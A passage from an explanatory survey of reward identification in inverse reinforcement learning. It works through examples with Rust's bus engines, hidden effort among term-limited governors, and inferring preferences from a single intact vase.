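| Replace an old engine | Φ(old) − 0.9Φ(new) | Ψ(old) − 0.9Ψ(new) |

Since the agent has only one reward function, the two columns must agree in every row. The middle rows imply that Φ and Ψ are equal. The top row then requires 0.45Φ(new) = 0.45Φ(old), so the potential is the same in both states and shaping adds the same amount to every reward. The observer therefore knows all four rewards up to an additive constant.

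The choice probabilities show this directly. The hilly route gave

r_keep(new) = 1.9 r_replace(new) − 0.9 r_replace(old) + 5,

and the flat route gives

r_keep(new) = 1.45 r_replace(new) − 0.45 r_replace(old) + 5.

Both equations can hold only if replacing an engine costs the same at either age. Rust had to assume this, but here it follows from the data. The owner in the scrap-value example pays 6 to replace an old engine and 5 to replace a new one. For that owner, the last terms would be 4.1 and 4.55, and the equations would correctly imply that the two costs differ by 1.

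### How much has to change

With more states, one difference between the routes is not enough. Suppose engines go from new to worn to old, one step per period, and the flat route differs only in that a new engine stays new half the time. The changed row requires Φ(worn) to equal the average of Φ(new) and Φ(worn). This makes Φ(new) equal to Φ(worn), but Φ(old) can still be anything. Setting Φ(old) to 10 and the others to 0 adds 10 to the reward for replacing an old engine, adds 1 to the reward for keeping an old engine, and subtracts 9 from the reward for keeping a worn one. The new reward still fits both routes perfectly. The observer has learned that a worn engine costs as much to replace as a new one, but nothing about the cost of replacing an old one. A third route, on which worn engines last longer, would provide that information.

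When one action has the same consequences in both environments, each row of transition probabilities that differs between them supplies at most one equation, and X states require X − 1 independent equations. A simple difference between the environments can supply them all. In Rust's model, a second fleet of identical buses that covered fewer miles a month would have different transition probabilities at nearly every mileage, which would be enough to supply the 89 equations needed for the 90 mileage intervals.

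Cao and colleagues proved the general result that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if only constant potentials produce the same change in both. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action, the tables I − βF_a for the two environments are placed side by side, and the results for all actions are stacked into one matrix with 2X columns. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2X − 1. The rank is 3 for the two-state engine, as required, but 4 instead of the required 5 for the three-state one. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time.

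The two agents can also face the same transition probabilities and differ only in their discount factors, provided the observer knows both factors. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) instead let the observer choose the environments and assume that the reward depends only on the state. They recover the reward up to a constant and a scale, because their agent always takes the best action and its choices therefore don't reveal the size of its rewards.

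Kim and colleagues (2021) use a single environment with a known final date and a reward that does not change over time. For example, an owner on the hilly route might start with a new engine and sell the bus after two periods, at a price the observer knows for each engine age. His choices in the second period reveal the difference between the rewards for keeping and replacing the engine at each age. His choices in the first period then reveal how much he wants to enter the second with a new engine, which is the missing number. Kim and colleagues proved their result for actions whose consequences are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended it to actions whose consequences are uncertain.

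### What has to stay the same

All the results for two environments assume that the reward is the same in both. The engine data can partly test this, because they supply four choice probabilities and there are only three reward differences to learn. If hills made an old engine cost 1 more to run, the two routes would give conflicting equations for keeping an old engine, and the observer would know something was wrong. But if the hilly route added 0.45 to the cost of keeping a new engine, perhaps for an extra inspection, no conflict would appear. The observer would fit both routes perfectly and wrongly conclude that replacing an old engine costs 1 more than replacing a new one.

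The agent must also know how the environments differ. Suppose the owner hasn't noticed that engines last longer on the flat route and replaces them there as often as on the hilly one. An observer who assumes he has noticed will infer that an old engine costs only 0.2 more to run than a new one, when it actually costs 2 more. The observer will also infer that replacement costs 3.4 for a new engine and 1.6 for an old one, instead of 5 for both. These rewards also fit the owner's choices on both routes perfectly, so the observer can't distinguish an owner who is unaware of the difference from one who doesn't care how old his engines will be.

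Two environments can also pass the rank test and still be too similar to be useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a good state, where the reward is 1 per period, and a bad state, where it is 0. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, one action taken in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely. If that effect is one percentage point, an agent with the true reward takes the action 49.8% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need around 50,000 choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence. If the observer picked the wrong reward and gave it to an agent that could choose its next state freely, the agent would choose the good state 29% of the time instead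 of 71%.

The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no rank test with the angle between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. The larger the angle, the less an error in fitting the behaviour can grow when the recovered reward is used in another environment. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

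Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of observed environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves on its own, unaffected by the agent or by the rest of the state. For example, someone's use of an umbrella reveals how much they dislike getting wet compared with carrying it, but not how much they prefer sunny days. Adding 100 to every reward on sunny days would change none of their choices, because they can't change the weather. This gap is harmless as long as whoever uses the inferred reward can't influence the weather either. But it matters for a scheduling assistant, which affects the weather a person experiences by choosing which day they go out.

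### Rewards that depend only on the state

Researchers can avoid the need for a second environment by assuming that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. The present reward then cancels when the observer compares two actions, which leaves

log [p_a(x) / p_J(x)] = β [F_a(x) − F_J(x)] V.

Choices now directly reveal differences in the value of future states. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the only potentials with the same expected next value under every action are constant. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is simple to check. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state by choosing different actions, and the reward is identified if these links connect all the states. The check would fail for a driver whose shifts alternate between day and night whatever he does, because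 he never chooses between the two.

An analyst can test the assumption that rewards depend only on the state, because it usually produces more equations than unknowns. On the hilly route, keeping an engine always leads to an old one and replacing it always leads to a new one. If the assumption held, the owner would replace new engines as often as old ones. He replaces 3.3% of new engines and 20.2% of old ones, which contradicts the assumption.

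The assumption is false whenever actions themselves have costs, and the test doesn't always detect this. Suppose a replacement engine arrives only next period, so the owner pays this period's running cost whatever he does, and pays 5 more if he orders a replacement. He would then replace 3.9% of engines at either age, and the state-only model would fit perfectly. But because that model has no replacement cost, it can fit such a low replacement rate only by assigning old engines a higher reward. The inferred reward is 3.6 per period higher for an old engine than for a new one, while the true reward is 2 lower. A machine that could renew engines for free would keep them old if it maximized the inferred reward.

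### A machine with other abilities

An AI system that learns a reward from people will often be able to do things that they can't. In the model, this is a change in transition probabilities, and the section on market entry showed that predictions after such a change usually depend on the normalization.

The bus section gave a second reward that fits the hilly route perfectly but makes an old engine worth more than a new one. Suppose a maintenance system adopts this reward and services engines so well that a new engine stays new for as long as the system keeps it. Under the true reward, the best plan is to keep the engine, which costs nothing. Under the inferred reward, keeping it costs 9 every period and replacing it costs 5, so the system replaces a new engine every period. For the human owner, the higher value of the old engine that followed offset the −9, but the system's engine never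 ages, so it gets no such offset. A system that copied the owner would have replaced only 3.3% of new engines.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine which ambiguities in the reward matter for which uses. They find that, for most kinds of data, every reward that fits the data leads to an optimal policy in the same environment.

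When the agent moves to a new environment, a second ambiguity matters in addition to potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, so an observer can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another without changing the average. On the flat route, keeping a new engine could give a reward of +100 if it stays new and −100 if it becomes old, and the owner would behave as he does now. Under the maintenance system, the same action would always give +100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's transition probabilities have changed, its expected reward in the new environment could be any number. Knowing the exact value v_a(x) of every action in every state would not remove this ambiguity.

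They note that the result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the engine examples, this ambiguity disappears, but potential shaping remains. Shaping would be harmless in every environment if it could use the potential of the actual next state. Here it can use only the expected potential, so it causes the same problem as in the market entry section.

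Other kinds of data can help. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited human comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every transition possible in the training environment, provided that people's errors follow the logit formula. The comparisons give no information about transitions that only a more capable machine could bring about.

Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't matter. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, Google inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. If discounting is negligible over a single trip, potential shaping adds the same amount to every route between two places, so it can't change which route is best. The recommendations also go to people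 who drive the same kinds of vehicles on the same roads as the drivers who supplied the data.

### Moving learned rewards in experiments

A reward can give optimal behaviour in a particular new environment without being identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The agent can't influence the wind, so the reward is never identified, but data from four wind patterns were enough to find the best behaviour under others. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, but the data still determined how the firm would behave if its productivity became much more volatile.

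In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the data cover the new environment less well. They generated sets of 10 environments with 20 states and five actions, collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, and tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. The environments in one kind of training set were all about equally different from one another, while the other kind included some near-duplicates and some unusual environments. The table gives the largest loss in any unseen environment, measured by the expert's true reward and multiplied by 100.

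| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer a reward, using all 10 environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copy behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the expert, as with the maintenance system. Using several environments cut the loss by more than 80% when they all differed. When the differences were uneven, using the environments in turn was barely better than copying, because many demonstrations came from environments that added little new information. To choose better ones, Villin and colleagues estimate which environment would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

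In another test with 100 mazes, this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach.

The conditions in these experiments favour reward inference because the simulated expert follows the assumed choice model exactly, knows each environment and has the same reward in all of them. Villin and colleagues suggest using the method where the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect, as when a robotics lab varies the weight or friction of the objects that a human operator handles. An observer studying people outside a laboratory usually has to wait for their circumstances to change, and must then consider whether their rewards changed too.

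## State governors: inferring rewards when only states are observed

The methods so far start from a record of the agent's choices, but often no such record exists. A lender sees whether a borrower repays but not how hard the borrower tried, and voters see a state's budget but not how hard its governor works. In the first section, an inspector who recorded engine ages but not replacements could infer the replacements only by knowing from another source how fast engines age.

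*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices* (Hu and Xin, 2019) gives conditions under which an observer can recover, from the sequence of states alone, how often the agent took each hidden action and what each action does. Earlier studies of hidden effort had relied on special features of their settings, such as a change in the threshold for a bonus.

### Two hidden actions in one record

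Suppose that each period the agent either makes an effort or shirks. Let F_e and F_s be the transition probabilities after each action, and p_t(x) the probability of effort in period t. The observer sees only the mixture

F_t(x′ | x) = p_t(x) F_e(x′ | x) + [1 − p_t(x)] F_s(x′ | x).

If p_t never changed, the observer would have only one distribution of next states for each present state and could not separate the agent's choices from their effects. Hu and Xin therefore study agents with a deadline. An executive close to retirement has less to gain from working hard and so does it less often, but what hard work achieves presumably stays the same. If so, any change in the transitions between states must come from the change in effort.

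This alone doesn't settle how much effort there was. Suppose effort falls from 80% to 50%. The distributions in both periods would be the same if effort had instead fallen from 100% to 62.5%, and "effort" produced what the agent's mixed behaviour produced in the first period. Further periods don't help, because each mixes the same two distributions, one with effort and one without.

To rule out such alternatives, Hu and Xin assume that the state is continuous, like income, and that the action shifts only its average:

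x′ = m_a(x) + noise.

The noise averages zero and has the same distribution after either action and in every period. The rival account violates this condition because its "effort" is itself a mixture, so its distribution has a different shape from that of shirking.

### Recovering effort from three moments

Fix one present state x and compare two periods. In each, the observer can calculate the mean μ of the next state, its variance ν and its third moment ξ. The third moment is the average cubed distance from the mean, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. With p for the probability of effort in that period,

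μ = p m_e + (1 − p) m_s

ν = (m_e − μ)(μ − m_s) + variance of the noise

ξ = (m_e − μ)(μ − m_s)(m_e + m_s − 2μ) + third moment of the noise.

The observer doesn't know the two noise terms, but they are the same in both periods, so they cancel when one period's equation is subtracted from the other's. Write S for the sum m_e + m_s and P for the product m_e m_s. The difference in variances then gives

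S = (ν₁ − ν₂ + μ₁² − μ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂),

and the difference in third moments gives

P = [ξ₁ − ξ₂ − μ₁(S − μ₁)(S − 2μ₁) + μ₂(S − μ₂)(S − 2μ₂)] / [2(μ₁ − μ₂)].

The two hidden means are the roots of m² − Sm + P = 0, and the probability of effort in each period is (μ − m_s)/(m_e − m_s).

For example, let the next state average 1 after effort and 0 after shirking, with symmetric noise of variance 1. The agent makes an effort 80% of the time in the first period and 50% in the second. The observer, who knows none of this, sees:

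| Next state | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Third moment | −0.096 | 0 |

The sum is S = (−0.09 + 0.39)/0.3 = 1 and the product is P = (−0.096 + 0.096)/0.6 = 0, so the equation is m² − m = 0, with roots 0 and 1. The probabilities of effort are 0.8/1 = 80% and 0.5/1 = 50%. The observer recovers all four numbers without seeing an action or assuming anything about the reward.

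The calculation needs a lot of data. The variance changes by only 0.09 between the periods, and with 142 agents in this state, the estimate of that change would have a standard error of about 0.2. The calculation also needs pairs of successive states, so a single snapshot isn't enough.

### When the noise changes

Now suppose the noise is slightly more or less variable in the second period than in the first, and the observer doesn't know this. Everything else stays the same.

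| True noise variance in second period | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean after shirking | 0.24 | 0 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Estimated mean after effort | 1.09 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Estimated effort, first period | 66% | 80% | 84% | 83% |
| Estimated effort, second period | 31% | 50% | 62% | 71% |

With a variance of 1.3, the observer concludes that effort hardly fell and overestimates the effect of effort by a factor of 2.4. The output looks plausible, since the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the implied noise variance is positive, at 0.35.

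Hu and Xin point out one condition that can be checked against the data. The quadratic must have two distinct real roots, so S² − 4P must be above zero. Here it is 5.8, but it would be positive in this example whatever the second period's noise variance was, so the check cannot detect this error.

Their equations allow a stronger test. Once the observer has the effort probabilities, they can use the two observed distributions to solve for the whole distribution of the noise twice, once from the results of effort and once from the results of shirking. The two answers must agree, and neither can contain a negative probability. If the noise in the last column is normal, the estimates imply a probability of about −4% that the next state falls below −1 after effort. With enough data, an observer who compared whole distributions would therefore catch a mistake that can't be detected from three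 moments.

Other mistakes would pass this test too. Suppose the agent never makes an effort, but a federal grant arrives 80% of the time in the first period and 50% in the second, and adds 1 to the next state when it does. The states then have the same distribution as in the original example. The observer would report that effort fell from 80% to 50%, and no test on the states could detect the mistake.

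Errors like these carry over to the inferred reward. Suppose the second period is the agent's last. Effort then has no later payoff, so its log odds equal its immediate reward relative to shirking. The true log odds are 0, so the agent is indifferent. With the noise variance at 1.3, the observer calculates 0.88 and concludes that the agent prefers effort to shirking. The true log odds are 1.39 higher in the first period than in the second, because the agent also considers the later payoff of effort. The observer estimates this difference at 0.72, about half its true value.

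### Which assumptions can be tested

The method depends on four main assumptions.

1. Each action has the same effects in every period. An analyst who sees the choices can test this directly, as Hu and Xin note. Without the choices, the comparison of whole distributions is only a partial test, as the grant example shows.
2. The action doesn't affect the noise. Suppose effort also makes results steadier, so that the noise variance is 0.8 after effort and 1.2 after shirking. The method then puts effort at 91% and 66% instead of 80% and 50%. The comparison of whole distributions can also detect some errors of this kind.
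3. The observer knows which action leads to the higher average. The quadratic gives two means but doesn't label them. With the labels reversed, the same data show effort rising from 20% to 50%. Hu and Xin assume that effort shifts the next state upwards, and no record of states can test this.
4. Something changes the agent's choices without changing what the actions do. The observer can check that the mean of the next state differs between the two periods, because otherwise the formulas divide by zero. But a difference in the mean doesn't show that choices caused it.

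For an agent with a deadline, time meets the fourth assumption if the first holds. An agent with no deadline behaves the same way in every period, so the observer needs another variable that affects the reward but not the transitions. For Zurcher, this variable could be the price of a new engine, which affects whether he replaces an old one but not how quickly engines wear. This requirement is nearly the reverse of the exclusion restriction used to estimate β, which needs a variable that changes the agent's prospects but not the present reward.

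When several firms compete, a rival's state can also affect a firm's choice without directly affecting the firm's own next state. For example, a firm's decision to expand depends on its rivals' capacity, but its own future capacity depends only on its current capacity and what it builds.

### Simulations

Hu and Xin don't use the moment formulas for estimation. They use maximum likelihood, which searches for the reward and transitions that make the recorded states most probable. The search uses flexible curves for m_e, m_s and the distribution of the noise, but a simple formula for the reward:

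reward = ωx − ρ for effort, and ωx for shirking.

ω is how much the agent gains from a higher state, and ρ is the cost of effort. For each candidate, the program solves the agent's problem to find the probability of effort. The estimated probabilities therefore depend on the reward formula, although the theorem holds without one.

Hu and Xin tested their method on simulated agents with ω = 0.8, ρ = 0.3 and a ten-period horizon, under four different transition rules. With 10,000 agents, the estimates of ω averaged between 0.84 and 0.88, and those of ρ between 0.33 and 0.35. For three of the four rules, the estimated probabilities of effort were very close to the simulated ones. They suspect that a few extreme values of the state caused the discrepancy in the fourth.

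These results provide weaker support than they first appear to. The estimates of ω were too high at every sample size, and under the simplest rule the error was slightly larger with 10,000 agents than with 100. The spread of the estimates also grew, from 0.003 to 0.014, although a hundred times as much data should have cut it to about a tenth. With 100 agents, the average estimates were close to 0.85 and 0.35 under all four rules. One possible explanation is that the search often stopped near its starting values. If so, the simulations provide little evidence about how well the data determine the reward.

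### Governors who cannot run again

The application covers 142 American governors between 1950 and 2000, all serving four-year terms and barred by term limits from running again. A little over half were in their first term, in states that allow only one in a row, and the rest were in their second. The state variable is the logarithm of state spending per head, adjusted for inflation. The hidden action is whether the governor makes an effort that year, and Hu and Xin assume effort raises spending. The reward follows the formula above, except that the cost of effort can vary with the governor's party, the share of elderly people in the state and whether the governor is in a first term.

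Hu and Xin's June 2019 version reports that governors were 31% more likely to shirk in the last year than in the first, although the figures in its table imply 30%. Their revision dated 1 July uses the same 142 governors but reports a 42% increase.

| Estimated probability of shirking | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All governors, June version | 60% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
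| All governors, July version | 54% | 59% | 67% | 77% |
| First-term governors, July version | 73% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Second-term governors, July version | 31% | 31% | 36% | 53% |

Hu and Xin suggest that second-term governors find effort less costly because voters re-elect the more competent ones. The differences by party and by share of elderly people were not significant.

One technical difference between the versions is that the July version forces the noise to average zero, as the theory requires, while the June version estimated its average. From June to July, the estimate of ω rose from 16 to 25 and its standard error fell from 7.3 to 0.5, so the estimated size of the effect is sensitive to such details.

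The reward formula largely determines that shirking rises over the term, and the data mainly determine how steep the rise is. In the model, effort benefits a governor only by raising spending in later years of the term, so a governor who values spending has less reason to make an effort as those years run out. In the last year, effort brings no later benefit, so shirking depends only on how much the governor dislikes effort.

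The raw averages give no independent sign that governors' effort declined steadily over the term. Log spending per head rose by 0.048 in the first year, 0.036 in the second, 0.034 in the third and 0.044 in the fourth. Unlike the method, though, these averages don't hold the previous year's spending fixed.

The estimated transitions raise a further doubt, because the method can infer effort only where effort changes the next state. At a log spending of 6.7, which is about average, the July coefficients predict 6.73 for the next year with effort and 6.76 without it, the opposite of the assumed order. Rounding in the published coefficients could account for the reversal, but effort would still raise spending by less than 1%. The estimated effect is large, very roughly 20%, only near the lowest and highest spending in the data. So for a typical governor, the estimate of effort must come mainly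 from the reward formula and from governors with unusually low or high spending.

Effort may also not mean higher spending. A governor elected to cut the budget would work hard to lower it. If low spending is the action that takes effort, the July estimates show effort rising from 54% to 77% over the term.

The abstract of Hu and Xin (2020), a later version with the same title, doesn't mention governors and cites only simulations in support of the method.

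### States with only a few values

The moment formulas need a continuous state because they represent an action as a shift in the state's average. If the state takes only a few values, an action also changes the shape of the distribution, and comparing two periods is not enough.

When the state has two values, such as a new engine and an old one, the observer learns one number per period for a given present state, the chance that the engine is new next period. The unknowns are that chance after each of the two actions, plus one choice probability per period. There are therefore two more unknowns than equations, however many periods the observer has.

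Hu and Xin solve this by recording a second variable that responds to the same action. An inspector might note both the engine's age and the number of spare engines in the workshop. Suppose that, given the action, the two variables change independently and each depends only on its own previous value. Any remaining association between their changes must then come from the hidden action. With enough variation, the pattern of association determines the choice probabilities and each variable's transition probabilities. Each variable must take at least as many values as there are actions, the action must affect both, and the observer still needs an assumption about which action is which.

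An observer with only one such variable can instead assume a reward formula and get the missing equations from the agent's optimization. This rules out nearby alternatives but not distant ones, so it determines the answer only locally. In Hu and Xin's simulations of a two-valued state, the estimates of ω and ρ averaged close to their true values, but the standard deviation was almost half the true value for ω and three quarters of it for ρ.

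### Hidden traits that persist

Governors may also differ in lasting ways that no variable records, such as competence. Those at a given level of spending in year 4 may differ in these ways from those at the same level in year 1, in which case comparing the two years would mix changes in effort with differences between governors.

In *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (2008), a draft of a paper published in 2012, Hu and Shum study hidden traits in data that do include choices. For Zurcher's buses, the trait could be his health or the condition of the roads. They prove that five successive periods of data identify the choice probabilities and transitions for each value of the trait, even if the trait changes over time. Four periods are enough if the transitions don't change from one period to the next.

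The proof treats observations from different periods as separate readings of the same hidden trait. This requires that last period's trait affect the current choice and recorded state only through the current trait and what the observer recorded last period. The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish the trait's values. This condition fails if the trait varies continuously but everything the observer records takes only a few values.

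Hu and Xin adapt the argument to data that don't record choices. They use the sequence of states to separate agents by trait, then apply the moment method within each group. This takes five periods if the trait can change. If it is fixed, the July version requires four periods, up from three in the June version. The governors' data cover five years, from the year before the term to its last year, which would in principle be just enough. But the published estimates allow only for recorded differences between governors, and 142 governors is a small sample to divide into unobserved groups.

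### From choice probabilities to rewards

Even when every assumption holds, the moment method recovers only choice probabilities and transition probabilities. An observer who had recorded every action would start with the same probabilities and would still need one more number per state to identify the reward. Hu and Shum describe their result as a possible first step towards identifying rewards, in the spirit of Magnac and Thesmar.

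The estimate of the governors' reward depends on an assumed formula, which holds the disutility of effort constant across spending levels and years and gives shirking no reward beyond the value of the spending itself. Other rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, shirking among first-term governors rises from 73% to 97%. A governor who cares nothing about future spending, but finds effort more tiring every year, would shirk at the same rates if the disutility of effort were 1.0, 1.6, 2.6 and 3.3 in successive years, measured in units of the taste shocks. The method for recovering hidden choices works equally well for this governor, because it requires stable transitions but not a stable reward.

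The two explanations differ on what would happen if a state added a fifth year to the term. Under Hu and Xin's formula, a governor in year 4 would then have as much to look forward to as one in year 3 does now, so the probability of shirking at the same level of spending would fall from about 97% to about 93%. Under the other explanation, a governor in year 4 would be just as tired as before and would still shirk about 97% of the time.

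## An intact vase: inferring rewards from a single state

The governors' records at least listed spending year by year. A snapshot shows the state at only one moment, for one agent or many.

### A fleet on one day

Suppose an inspector visits a large fleet of the simplified engines from the bus section, where a kept engine is always old next period and a replaced one is new. 30% of the engines are new, and the inspector knows that this share is stable. Replacements must then equal 30% of the fleet each period:

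0.3 p_replace(new) + 0.7 p_replace(old) = 0.3.

An owner satisfies this equation by replacing 30% of engines at random, by replacing 3/7 of old engines and no new ones, or by replacing every new engine and no old ones. In the last case, the same buses have new engines forever.

These owners want different things. The table shows three similar but less extreme owners and the rewards that explain their behaviour. It uses β = 0.9 and Rust's two restrictions: replacing an engine costs the same at any age, and keeping a new one has a reward of 0.

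| Replaces new engines | Replaces old engines | Reward from replacing | Reward from keeping an old engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | −8.0 | −4.3 |
| 30% | 30% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 4% | +4.9 | +5.3 |

The last owner enjoys both replacing engines and running old ones. That is implausible, but nothing in the snapshot rules it out.

In general, write μ(x) for the share of agents in state x. If the shares are stable, then for every state x′

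μ(x′) = Σ μ(x) p_a(x) F_a(x′ | x), summing over states x and actions a.

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) derives the same condition for large populations whose members affect one another. The condition gives one equation per state, but one is redundant because the shares sum to one. A snapshot therefore gives X − 1 equations for (A − 1)X choice probabilities, even if the observer knows every transition probability. Recovering rewards from the choice probabilities then requires another X numbers, as in the bus section.

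With two actions, the snapshot is only one equation short, and we can sometimes supply it with common sense. In Rust's model, the mileages of a stable fleet, like the ages in a census, would determine the replacement rate in every mileage interval except the first, and nobody would replace an engine there. The fleet has to be stable because buses bought in the same year would have similar mileages for reasons unrelated to Zurcher's decisions.

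The shortage of equations grows with the number of actions. In *ChoiceRank*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2016) tried to infer which links people click on a website from the number of visits to each page. A site with n pages gives about n equations for up to n² click probabilities. They reduced the unknowns to n by assuming that each page j has a single strength λ_j, and that a reader clicks on j with probability λ_j divided by the total strength of the pages linked from the current one.

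Maystre and Grossglauser's formula is the logit model with a reward that depends only on the state, where λ_j = exp(βV(j)), so it has the same identification gap. If two groups of pages never appear as alternatives on the same page, multiplying one group's strengths by any positive number does not change the click probabilities. They added a prior distribution over the strengths, which always selects one answer. Their estimates closely matched records of actual clicks on English Wikipedia and a Hungarian news site, but most observers with only a snapshot have no such records to check against.

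Biologists have the same problem, because measuring the gene activity of a single cell destroys it. *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots* (Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons why different histories can produce the same distribution of cells. Cells may move through a cycle of states or fluctuate at random, and they may enter or leave the population at unknown rates. Unknown entry and exit rates would affect the inspector too. A company that sold each bus when its engine wore out and bought a new bus would have many new engines without ever replacing one. Weinreb and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming, among other things, that there are no cycles and that entry and exit rates are known. Their predictions for blood-forming cells agreed with earlier experiments.

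An engineer who only wants a machine to produce the same states can avoid much of this. *f-IRL* (2020) trains an agent to reproduce an expert's distribution of states and produces a reward as a by-product. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works without expert actions or trajectories, but it matches the distribution directly and learns no reward. A close match is weak evidence about what the expert wanted, since all three owners in the table match the 30% exactly.

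### One vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) asked what a robot can learn from a single state of a home. They reasoned that people have already arranged the rooms they live in to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a new robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

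A short calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase breaks it with probability 1/2 on each trip across the room, and someone who does care never breaks it. The robot starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to be either. After n trips, an indifferent person's vase is still intact with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that Alice cares is

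1 / (1 + 1/2ⁿ).

This is 2/3 after one trip and 0.97 after five.

If a barrier had protected the vase, it would have survived no matter who lived there, so the probability should stay at 1/2. A robot that can't see the barrier will still calculate 0.97. A more careful robot might allow a 10% chance that something unseen protects the vase. It would calculate 0.89 after five trips, and further trips could never raise that above 0.91. Beyond that point, the robot would learn more from looking for a barrier than from knowing that the vase had survived another year.

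An observer also learns little from the intact vase about how much Alice cares about it. Suppose breaking it lowers her reward by c, in units of the taste shocks, and the routes through and around it are otherwise equally good. If she thinks only about the current trip, she breaks it with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ). The chance that it survives five trips is 3% if c is 0, 21% if c is 1 and 97% if c is 5. This chance keeps rising towards 100% as c grows, so no finite value of c fits the intact vase best.

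A prior distribution keeps the estimate of c finite. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, the most probable c after five trips is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, and 4.7 with a standard deviation of 10. The observation makes the estimate positive, but the prior largely determines its size, which the robot needs to decide how long a detour the vase is worth.

### Adding up the possible pasts

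Shah and colleagues describe each state x of the room by a list of features f(x), such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(x), and the robot has to infer the weights θ. The robot finds the room in state x₀ and knows that Alice acted for T periods before it arrived. She could have taken many routes through the room in that time.

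If the robot had watched Alice, it could use standard inverse reinforcement learning. Instead, it has to add up the probabilities of everything she might have done:

P(x₀ | θ) = Σ P(x₋T) Π p_a(x_t) F_a(x_{t+1} | x_t).

The sum covers every past, meaning every sequence of states and actions that ends in x₀. The product covers the T periods in each past, and P(x₋T) is the probability of its starting state. The choice probabilities p_a depend on θ and come from the logit model with a final period and no discounting.

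The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the θ that makes x₀ most probable, after allowing for a bell-curve prior:

1. Guess θ and solve Alice's problem, working backwards from the last period, to get her choice probabilities.
2. Work forwards from the starting state to find how likely she was to reach each state in each period, including x₀ in the last.
3. For each past that ends in x₀, compare its features with those Alice would be expected to produce under the current θ. Average these differences, giving more weight to more probable pasts.
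4. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the pasts than expected, lower the others, and repeat until θ settles.

Listing every possible past would take too long, so the algorithm combines pasts that pass through the same state. The third step also corrects for chance, because Alice chose her actions but not their random results.

In the vase example, the first guess might be that Alice cares about nothing. We would then expect her to break the vase fairly often. But vases don't mend themselves, so if the vase is intact now, it was never broken. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight on broken vases.

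Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the method in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes care, and few rewards would lead to that, so an intact vase is informative about the reward. A dusty vase is not informative, because vases gather dust under almost any reward.

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which the robot moves from square to square. Except in an easy version of one test, the reward that the designer gives the robot omits something Alice cares about. The robot maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple λ of the designer's reward, because the inferred reward probably ranks x₀ as the best possible state, in which case a robot maximizing it alone would do nothing. They tuned λ for their algorithm and for the methods they compared it with.

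One of those methods follows the designer's reward alone. Another also penalizes any change in the features of x₀. The third, relative reachability, penalizes actions that make other states harder to reach.

| | Designer's reward only | Penalize change | Relative reachability | Simulate the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Fragile toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
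| Apples to pick, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Train needs batteries, and the designer says so | Works | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Works |
| Train needs batteries, and the designer doesn't say so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
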